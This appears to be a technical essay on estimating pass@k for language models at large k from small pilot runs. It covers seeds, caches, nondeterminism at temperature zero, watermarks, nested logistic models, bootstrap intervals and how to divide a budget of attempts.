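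The usual remedy is to give each worker a different seed. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the manual for a reinforcement learning library, describes adding each worker's number to the seed. This works if a worker sets its seed once and draws all its random numbers from the resulting sequence, but not if it gives its attempts consecutive seeds. Worker 0 then uses seeds 0 to 124, worker 1 uses 1 to 125, and the eight workers use only 132 different seeds in total, which gives a chance of success of 0.73 at p = 0.01. Picking seeds at random is safe if the range is large. If 1,000 attempts each pick a seed from 1,000 values, they use about 632 different seeds. With four billion values, the chance of any repeat is about 0.0001.

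The default settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, can also produce duplicates. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the seed defaults to 0 and users can't unset it, which keeps results consistent across runs even at temperatures above zero. With the previous engine, according to an older edition of the same page, users had to set a seed themselves to get repeatable results. Someone who now pools ten runs of 100 attempts at a problem may have only 100 distinct draws. At p = 0.01, that lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.99996 to 0.63. The repetition may be incomplete, since vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default. Published cases of this mistake are hard to find, which could mean that it is rare or that few researchers look for it.

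Sharing random numbers between different models is harmless for pass@k, because each model still makes k distinct draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* proposes this sharing so that comparisons between models control for sampling randomness.

### Response caches and prefix caches

A response cache stores a model's answers and returns a stored answer when a new request matches an earlier one on a set of properties called the key. If every attempt at a problem has the same key, every attempt after the first returns a copy of the first answer, and pass@k equals pass@1 for every k. For the 8B model on MATH, a researcher would measure a pass@100 of 0.27 instead of 0.83.

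A prefix cache stores only the intermediate results of processing the prompt. The model still computes new probabilities for each token of the answer, and the program still draws new random numbers, so attempts that share a prefix cache are as independent as attempts without one. Providers often call prefix caching "prompt caching", which makes it easy to confuse with a response cache.

Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, supports both kinds. UK AISI's *Caching* lists the properties in the response cache's key: the model's name and address, the prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the epoch number. An epoch is one pass through the benchmark, so ten epochs produce ten separate answers to each problem. Setting `per_epoch=False` can still produce duplicates because it removes the epoch number from the key. Duplicates can also occur if a program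 calls the model several times with the same prompt inside one epoch, since the keys match and the later calls should return the first answer.

Cached answers also last for a week by default, so if a researcher runs ten epochs on Monday and ten more on Wednesday with the cache on, the second set repeats the first. If a provider reassigns a model name to a new model, the cache may still return the old model's answers. UK AISI therefore recommends using names that include a version date.

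HELM, another evaluation framework, leaves it to the user to avoid repeated cached answers. According to HELM's *Model request API*, requests have a `random` field, and users should expect different responses to the same request if they change its value. A loop that sends the same request 100 times without changing this field may get 100 copies of one answer. The user can instead ask for many completions in a single request. Each result also has a flag that shows whether it came from the cache, so a researcher can check for repeats afterwards.

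According to *Response Cache*, the lmms-eval tool logs every response but reuses only those from deterministic settings, so repeated sampled attempts always go to the model.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the program takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers, so every attempt should be identical, but in practice the outputs often differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much completions vary at temperature zero. The lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

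The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. A user's output can therefore change with the number of other people using the service. When the lab replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

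Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature zero they can change the chosen token only where the top two are almost tied. In the earlier example, the top token has a probability of 0.70 and the only token leading to a correct answer has 0.03. Ordinary sampling selects the correct token about 30 times in 1,000 attempts, but rounding at temperature zero will never select it.

Even when two continuations are nearly tied, rounding does not select them in proportion to the model's probabilities. Rounding switched between "Queens" and "New York City", so they must have been almost equally probable after the first 102 tokens. Sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen them about equally often, but at temperature zero the split was 992 to 8.

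The 80 texts also aren't 80 independent draws, because they all share a long opening. Even if they were independent, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 would have a 0.55 chance of at least one success in 80 draws, compared with 0.99996 in 1,000 sampled attempts. The variation depends on the batch size, so attempts that the server processes at the same time tend to vary in the same way. A pilot run at a quiet hour might show less variation than a large run at a busy one.

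Studies of older models found similar variation. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs still varied at temperature zero, though less than at 0.5 or 1. The programs passed a similar share of tests at all three settings. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), by Atil and colleagues, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at settings meant to be deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The gap between the score from picking the best of the ten answers to each question and the score from picking the worst reached 70%. The best score is a pass@10, so repeating a question at temperature zero can sometimes help a lot. But both figures are the largest across all the models and tasks, and a researcher can't predict or control the size of the effect.

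Removing the variation makes a server slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 sequences took 42 seconds with the improved version and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another serving program. SGLang users can also set a seed for each request, so attempts sampled at a temperature above zero can be both independent and repeatable if each has its own seed.

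### Watermarks that repeat an output

Some providers may want to mark their models' text so that software can recognize it later. They can do this by replacing the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. A detector that has the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text follows them.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *GumbelSoft* why one popular watermark always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. With fresh random numbers, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. With a fixed key, the random numbers depend only on the preceding text, so the same prompt leads to the same first token, then the same second token, and so on through the whole answer. Fu and colleagues restore variety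 by skipping the watermark at random, shifting the key, or choosing randomly among the tokens with the highest totals.

Averaged over possible keys, each of these outputs has exactly the model's probabilities, so its chance of success is p. But if k attempts share one key, they amount to a single draw, and pass@k is p for every k. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a scheme weakly distortion-free if it preserves the probabilities of one output, and strongly distortion-free if it also preserves the joint probabilities of several. The paper proves that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free when outputs share keys. It also argues that sharing is unavoidable, because a detector that had to try very many keys would find a match in almost any text.

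Their experiment shows that the repetition can be nearly complete. They generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with and without a watermark, and measured the gap between the two average scores for each prompt. On translation, two models without watermarks differed by 0.77 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. The gap was 5.64 with the Gumbel watermark and 5.54 with a second scheme that is deterministic for a fixed key. If all 100 watermarked responses were copies, their average would vary as much as a single response, and the gap should be about √(1.01/0.02) = 7.1 times the gap between models without watermarks. The measured ratios are 7.3 and 7.2.

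Other schemes keep some randomness. One arranges the tokens in an order that depends on the key, removes the first half of the total probability and doubles the rest. Suppose a problem depends on one step where the right token has a probability of 0.01 and a wrong token has 0.99. The right token comes first under half the keys, and its probability falls to 0. Under the other half, its probability rises to 0.02. As with the problem that half the prompt wordings hide, pass@1,000 is 0.50.

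In their watermark study, Wu and colleagues propose a milder version with a parameter β between 0 and 0.5. The first half of the probability shrinks to a total of β, and the second half grows to 1 - β. The table shows the resulting pass@1,000 for this one-step example and the share of watermarked texts that Wu and colleagues detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| β | Success rates under the two kinds of key | pass@1,000 | Detected |
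|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.02 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 and 0.019 | 0.82 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 and 0.018 | 0.93 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.006 and 0.014 | 0.999 | 41% |

A small β therefore recovers most of the lost pass@k in this example at little cost in detection.

Watermarks for image generators have a similar but weaker effect. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) generated 60 images for each of 60 prompts with one fixed key. Two older methods reduced the variety of images per prompt by 9.1% and 13.2%, a third left it unchanged, and the paper's own method kept it within 1.3% of normal.

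### Arithmetic sampling

Shared randomness can also spread attempts out. Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, assign every possible text its own segment between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the text's probability. Texts with the same opening lie next to each other. One number between 0 and 1, called a code, then determines a whole text. Ordinary sampling amounts to choosing each code at random. Arithmetic sampling instead takes N evenly spaced codes and shifts them all by the same random amount b:

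c_i = i/(N + 1) + b, for i from 1 to N

A code that passes 1 wraps around to 0. Each code is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so each attempt, taken alone, succeeds with probability p. But codes are at least 1/(N + 1) apart, so a text with a probability below that can't appear twice. The gap that wraps around from the last code to the first is twice as wide, so a text is certain to appear at least n times only if its probability is above (n + 1)/(N + 1). Vilnis and colleagues give the threshold as n/(N + 1), which doesn't account for this wider gap.

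The effect on pass@k is largest if all the correct answers share an opening that no wrong answer has, so that they form one unbroken segment. For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is:

| Attempts | Independent | Arithmetic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.990 |
| 200 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

With 50 attempts, the codes are 0.0196 apart and the segment is 0.01 long, so at most one attempt can succeed. The attempts are slightly negatively correlated, and the number of successes is underdispersed, with a variance of 0.25, about half the binomial value of 0.495. The binomial forecast of pass@50 is therefore too low.

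Real gains are probably smaller. Many answers can begin the same way and end differently, so the correct ones usually lie in many short segments mixed with wrong ones. Evenly spaced codes then hit them about as often as random codes would. If the correct segments happened to be spaced like the codes, the attempts would mostly succeed or fail together, lowering pass@k.

The measured gains are modest. Vilnis and colleagues translated English sentences into French with a small model and scored the best of N translations of each sentence, which resembles pass@k. With 20 translations, the average best BLEU score was 49.39 for arithmetic sampling and 48.68 for ordinary sampling, and with five it was 43.20 and 42.74. The standard deviation of the estimated average score fell more, to half that of ordinary sampling at about 16 samples. Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample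 Inference for Large Language Models*, found a gain of 3 to 5 points on GSM8K, but they scored the most common answer among the samples, so the result is only weak evidence about pass@k.

### Checking a log for duplicates

The simplest check is to count the exact repeats among the attempts at a problem and compare them with the number that independent sampling would produce. If q_a is the probability of the complete text a, then n independent attempts contain on average

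n(n - 1)/2 × Σ q_a²

identical pairs. A researcher can estimate the sum by averaging the probabilities of the texts in the log, because each text appears there in proportion to its probability. Tools such as HELM record the logarithm of this probability for each output. It has to be the probability under the temperature and truncation that the run used, which may differ from the one recorded.

Independent sampling is expected to produce almost no identical pairs of long answers. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is about 7 in 10 billion. Even if every answer were that probable, 1,000 independent attempts would contain about 0.0004 identical pairs on average. The eight workers that share one list of seeds would produce 3,500 identical pairs.

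Independent attempts often repeat short answers. If each token of a ten-token answer has probability 0.95, the whole answer has probability 0.60, and two independent attempts both give it with probability 0.60² = 0.36. That makes about 180,000 identical pairs in 1,000 attempts, and the 3,500 pairs of copies would be hard to notice among them. It then helps to compare attempts in the same position, such as each worker's fifth attempt. If workers share seeds, these match every time, while attempts in different positions match only a little over a third of the time.

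Rounding can also hide a reused seed. Two attempts with the same random numbers may start identically and then diverge after a near tie between tokens, leaving no exact repeat to count. Their shared opening will still be much longer than expected by chance, so a researcher can run the same comparison on the first 50 or 100 tokens.

Only repeated texts that come from a reused seed or a cache should be deleted, and the log has to contain the seeds and cache flags to identify them. Deleting every repeated text can distort the estimated success rate. For example, if 100 independent attempts contain the same wrong answer 95 times and five different right answers, deleting the repeats leaves six texts, five of them right, and raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.83.

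## Forecasting for the way the large run will be sampled

The same pilot can lead to different forecasts, because pass@k at large k depends on how the large run spreads its attempts. Before running the pilot, a forecaster should therefore write down how many wordings the large run will use for each problem, how many attempts it will make with each, and its temperature, truncation, effort and token limit. The forecaster should also record how the software assigns seeds, whether a cache can return stored answers, and which verifier grades the attempts.

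Prompt wordings and sampling settings need different treatment, because a set of paraphrases is one of many interchangeable samples, while a researcher chooses a temperature on purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) therefore models evaluation noise with wordings as random effects and temperature as a fixed effect. The simplest way to forecast is to run the pilot with the large run's settings and verifier, so that the statistical model has to describe only problems and wordings.

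### A pilot with three levels

A pilot can use the same sampling plan as the large run if that plan keeps one random wording per problem or draws a new random wording for every attempt. In both cases, a model of variation between problems is enough.

Plans in between are harder to forecast. A pilot of 50 attempts per problem can't reproduce a run with ten wordings and 100 attempts on each. The forecaster has to measure how much the success rate varies between wordings and calculate the forecast from that, which takes a pilot with several wordings per problem and several attempts per wording.

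The pilot needs several wordings per problem and several attempts per wording to separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to difficulty. Let p_ic be the success rate of problem i under wording c, p̄_i its average over wordings, and s the overall success rate. Two attempts both succeed with probability E[p_ic²] if they share a problem and a wording, E[p̄_i²] if they share only the problem, and s² if they are at different problems. The variance due to wording is E[p_ic²] − E[p̄_i²], and the variance due to difficulty is E[p̄_i²] − s². Estimating E[p_ic²] requires repeated attempts at the same wording, and estimating E[p̄_i²] requires attempts at different wordings of the same problem.

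The wordings should be interchangeable versions of the same question. In Messing's data on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. Messing excluded a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many responses that the token limit cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance that involves prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

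### The nested model and the simulation

The model works with the logit of the success rate, which is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 - p):

logit(p_ic) = μ + a_i + b_ic

Here μ is the overall level. The problem effects a_i and wording effects b_ic are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, respectively. Given p_ic, the number of successes in n attempts is binomial. On this scale, a given wording effect multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether the problem is easy or hard, and the success rate stays between 0 and 1. If all problems share a few prompt templates, the model also needs an effect for each template, because a bad template lowers the success rate on every problem.

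The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Fit μ, σ_a and σ_b to the pilot counts by maximum likelihood. Standard software for multilevel logistic regression does this.
2. Draw a problem effect a.
3. Draw a wording effect b for each wording the large run will use on one problem, and convert each sum μ + a + b into a success rate p_c.
4. Multiply the values of (1 - p_c)^(r_c) over the wordings, where r_c is the number of distinct draws with wording c. The product is the problem's miss rate.
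5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100,000 simulated problems, average the miss rates, and subtract the average from 1.

Counting distinct draws in step 4 accounts for reused seeds. Simulating single attempts is unnecessary because the product already gives the exact probability that they all fail. If the large run will use the pilot's own problems, step 2 should draw each problem's effect from the values compatible with its pilot count.

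A forecaster who suspects that a share pi_0 of the problems are impossible can multiply the forecast by 1 - pi_0. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues tested related models on three coding benchmarks and found that modeling an explicit share of zeros was particularly informative in a setting where many success rates were near zero.

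### A worked forecast of pass@1,000

Suppose a pilot has 100 problems, five paraphrases of each and ten attempts per paraphrase, for 5,000 attempts, and the fit gives μ = -5, σ_a = 2 and σ_b = 1.5. These invented numbers describe a hard benchmark on which wording matters a lot. A typical problem with a typical wording has a success rate of 0.7%, and a wording one standard deviation better multiplies the odds of success by 4.5. The average success rate s is 0.052.

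The forecaster can check the fit's predictions against the pilot. Two attempts at the same problem should both succeed 1.8% of the time with the same wording and 1.0% of the time with different wordings, compared with 0.3% for attempts at two different problems. The pilot contains 22,500 pairs of attempts at the same problem with the same wording and 100,000 with different wordings.

In one simulated problem, a = -2, so a typical wording has a success rate of 0.0009. With one random wording for all 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.58. It rises to 0.85 with ten wordings of 100 attempts each, and to 0.94 with a new wording for every attempt. Averaging over all problems gives the forecasts below.

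| Forecast | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|
| Plug-in formula | 1.00 |
| Variation between problems only | 0.90 |
| Nested model, one wording per problem | 0.81 |
| Nested model, ten wordings with 100 attempts each | 0.92 |
| Nested model, new wording for every attempt | 0.94 |

The model in the second row pools the 50 attempts at each problem regardless of wording, and treats the average rate over the five sampled paraphrases as the problem's fixed rate. Its forecast is therefore close to correct for a large run that also uses five paraphrases, with 200 attempts each. The forecast is nine points too high for a run that keeps one wording and four points too low for a run that changes the wording on every attempt.

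A pilot with one wording per problem would have done worse at distinguishing between the plans, because it can estimate only the total variance on the logit scale, σ_a² + σ_b² = 6.25. Every split of that total gives the same forecast of 0.81 for a one-wording run. For a run with a new wording each time, the forecast is 0.81 if σ_b is 0, 0.87 if σ_b is 1, and 0.94 if σ_b is 1.5.

For plans small enough to fit inside the pilot, the forecaster can check the simulation without the model. With r attempts on each of two wordings, the miss rate of a problem is estimated by

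C(n - x_1, r)/C(n, r) × C(n - x_2, r)/C(n, r)

averaged over all pairs of the problem's wordings, where x_1 and x_2 are the successes in n attempts. In the example, the nested model predicts a pass@10 of 0.22 with one wording and 0.29 with a new wording for each attempt. The pilot can test the first figure directly, along with two wordings of five attempts or five wordings of two.

Agreement at k = 10 is weak support for a forecast at k = 1,000. In this example, nearly half of the 100 problems would have no success in their 50 pilot attempts. The forecaster's assumed normal curve on the logit scale determines how many of those problems the large run is predicted to solve.

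### Which way each mismatch pushes the forecast

A forecaster who doesn't model a difference between the pilot and the large run can often still predict the direction of the resulting error.

| Pilot or forecast | Large run | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled success rate for all problems | One wording per problem, or random wordings | Too high | Problems differ, k is at least 2, and the pooled rate is accurate |
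| One random wording per problem | Several wordings per problem | Too low | Both draw on the same collection, and success rates differ between wordings |
| Many wordings, pooled by problem | One random wording per problem | Too high | Same as above |
| Fresh attempts | Reused seeds or cached answers, counted as fresh | Too high | Some success rates lie strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Reused seeds or cached answers | Fresh attempts | Too low | The forecaster uses the combinatorial estimator, so k is no larger than the pilot |
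| One temperature | Another temperature | Either | Too high if the change lowers success rates on problems with rates near 1/k |
| No allowance for never-solved problems | Any plan | Too high in the end | k is large enough, though the forecast can be too low before that |
| Verifier that accepts some wrong answers | Stricter verifier | Too high | Wrong acceptances outweigh wrong rejections on the problems that are still open at k |

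The rows about wordings assume that wordings are drawn at random. If the pilot used a carefully written prompt and the large run replaces it with worse variants, the pilot's forecast can be too high.

Errors can also cancel. A pilot that pools five wordings overestimates pass@k for a run with one wording, while a beta distribution with too many hopeless problems underestimates it. A forecast may be accurate only because such errors offset each other, and it may fail when the sampling plan changes.

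### Forecasts checked against 10,000 attempts

Kazdan and colleagues provide the most direct test of forecasts from small pilots. They assume that each attempt at a problem is a fresh draw with a fixed success rate, strictly between 0 and 1, and that these rates follow a beta distribution across problems. In their main comparison, on mathematics and coding data, each forecast uses 10,000 attempts, about 80 for each of 128 problems, and is judged by its error at values of k up to 1,000.

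The oldest of the three methods compared fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends it to larger k. This treats the pilot's estimates at different k as separate observations, although they all come from the same counts and have different variances. The extended lines often exceeded 1, which is impossible for a pass rate. The second method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts each problem's observed success rate into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins. Its forecasts were consistently too low at large k. The beta-binomial fit, which uses the counts themselves, came closest to the measured values. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

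Part of that advantage may come from how the attempts were allocated. The other two methods gave each problem the same number of attempts. The beta-binomial fit was paired with a rule that gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues say the rule's own benefit is hard to isolate on their real data. In a simulation with 64 problems, 256 attempts and uniformly distributed success rates, the beta-binomial fit had a typical error of 0.4 points with equal allocation and 0.2 with the rule. The binned fit had errors of 17 and 5 points, respectively. The uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so the simulated success rates matched the beta-binomial fit's assumption.

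Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reused the same kind of log and reported the errors numerically. They calculated the success counts that an unlimited supply of similar problems would produce with 64 attempts each, fitted a beta-binomial to them, and compared its pass@1,000 with the value from the 10,000 attempts. The comparison in the table uses success rates with half a success added to each problem, so that none is exactly zero.

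| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 from 10,000 attempts | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.957 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.319 | 0.277 |

The forecasts are within about four percentage points, which is good for an extrapolation from 64 attempts to 1,000, but they look worse when judged by the miss rate. On GSM8K, the forecast miss rate is one problem in 100,000, while the measured rate is about one in 500. The gap comes from a single problem with a success rate of 0.0013, far below all the others, which a beta distribution doesn't capture. The measured CodeContests value depends on the convention of adding half a success, because 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. Without that addition, the measured value is 0.287, and the forecast nearly matches it.

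None of this tests variation between conditions, because Brown and colleagues kept the prompt and settings fixed. Kazdan and colleagues shuffled each log and took the pilot from it, so the pilot and the large run had the same wording, temperature and verifier, and shuffling spread any drift over both. The nested model's σ_a and σ_b can't be separated in such data, but they don't need to be, because the large run keeps the pilot's wording. The result supports beta-binomial forecasts for a run that repeats the pilot's prompt, but it is not evidence about a run that rephrases the question.

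In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extend the method to mixtures of up to four beta distributions and test it on 104 pairs of model and benchmark with 80 attempts per problem. From ten attempts, they forecast the average of pass@1 through pass@60 with a mean error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 points when they put each problem's observed rate into the formula. The combinatorial estimator was better when k was no larger than the number of pilot attempts. They also apply the mixture to prompts, using each prompt's score over many questions as the unit. But each fit describes either problems or prompts, and they note that their model leaves out shared question difficulty, among other things. A forecast for ten wordings with 100 attempts each needs to account for variation across both problems and prompts.

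### What a shallow pilot cannot settle

The miss rate (1 - p)^k is a polynomial of degree k in p, so its average over problems depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. Singh and Singh prove that counts from n attempts per problem determine only the first n of these averages. When k exceeds n, different distributions of success rates can produce the same counts but different pass@k, even with an unlimited number of problems.

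One of their examples starts from success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which the miss rate is 1/(k + 1). They construct a second benchmark with a finite set of success rates, all above zero. It produces exactly the same counts in 64 attempts, but its miss rate eventually falls exponentially in k.

They also calculated how wide the ambiguity is on real logs. For the 8B model on MATH, counts from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with any pass@1,000 between 0.832 and 0.999. For CodeContests, the range is 0.225 to 0.497. With 64 attempts, the range on MATH shrinks to 0.932 to 0.934. These ranges assume that the forecaster knows the count distribution exactly, but a benchmark of 128 problems only gives an estimate of it.

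So a forecaster should fit more than one distribution shape. If a beta distribution, a normal curve on the logit scale and a version with a share of never-solved problems fit the pilot data equally well but give pass@1,000 of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.82, the forecaster should report all three.

### Intervals from resampling whole problems

Even with the right shape, the fitted parameters are uncertain, because another pilot would have contained other problems. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without new model calls. The forecaster draws 100 problems with replacement from the pilot's 100, keeping all the wordings and attempts for each drawn problem, then refits the model and reruns the simulation to get a new forecast. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval.

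Resampling single attempts would give intervals that are much too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 problems, with an average score of 0.4825. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while grouping them by problem gave 7.3. Adding more attempts at the same 20 problems kept shrinking the first figure, but the second stayed high. Adding up a separate standard error for each problem also fails, because a problem with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero even though its success rate may not be zero.

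Published scores have this weakness. According to Messing, the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks. The intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing accounted for variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that runs the model as an agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

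Intervals that account for the grouping can be wide. For 20 models on AIME 2025, with five attempts at each problem, Tironi and colleagues got intervals 25 to 30 points wide using a formula that, like the bootstrap, allows for the choice of problems. All of them contained the value from 80 attempts per problem. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the 80 attempts were at the same 30 problems and the intervals allow for a different set.

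Whether to resample problems depends on which problems the large run will use. If it will use the pilot's own problems, the forecaster should keep them all and simulate new pilot counts from the fitted model, which gives narrower intervals. If it will use new problems, the forecaster should resample the pilot's problems and also include the randomness of the large run. In the worked example with one wording, pass@1,000 on 100 new problems has a standard deviation of 3.9 points even if the forecaster knows μ, σ_a and σ_b exactly. No bootstrap interval accounts for a wrong choice of shape, because every refit uses the same shape.

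### More problems, more wordings or more repeats

For the average score, the answer follows from a variance formula. With N problems, V wordings of each and R attempts per wording, the variance of the average is

σ_P²/N + σ_W²/(N V) + σ_R²/(N V R)

where the three variances, now on the scale of right-or-wrong marks, belong to problems, to wordings of the same problem and to repeats of the same wording. Messing uses a longer version with terms for shared templates, judges and temperatures. In the worked example, σ_P² is 0.0076, σ_W² is 0.0081 and σ_R² is 0.0338. The table spends the same 5,000 attempts in five ways.

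| Problems | Wordings per problem | Attempts per wording | Standard error of s, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 1.3 |

New problems help most because they reduce all three terms. When no more problems are available, new wordings are better than repeats. The second row is only slightly worse than the first, and its two attempts per wording let the forecaster estimate σ_b.

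Messing tested this order of priorities on MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the estimated score. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first and then, once they ran out, adding prompt versions. At larger budgets, the second design had about half the error of asking every question once with a single prompt.

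Repeated samples help more when two models are compared on the same problems, because much of the variation in problem difficulty cancels. Wang found that on MATH-500 the noise from repeated answers was typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions in such comparisons. On HumanEval, comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over repeats lowered the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

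Another reason a forecast of pass@1,000 needs many attempts at each problem is that testing more problems can't make up for having too few attempts at each. Suppose a forecaster can make 5,000 attempts with the 8B model on a benchmark like MATH. With 16 attempts at each of 312 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 1.4 points, but the forecast still has the 17-point range that Singh and Singh calculated. With 64 attempts at each of 78 problems, the standard error doubles to 2.8 points, but that range shrinks to a fraction of a point in the ideal case.

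Extra attempts are most useful on hard problems. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for an estimate that puts each problem's observed solve rate into the pass@k formula, the best number of attempts at a problem with solve rate p is proportional to the square root of p(1 - p)^(2k-1). That number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000. A problem that the model has already solved several times needs no more attempts.

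Which pilot attempts count towards depth depends on how the large run will be sampled. If the large run will keep one wording, depth is the number of attempts per wording, so 50 attempts spread evenly over five paraphrases have a depth of ten. If it will change the wording for every attempt, depth is the number of different wordings, so the best pilot uses each wording once.
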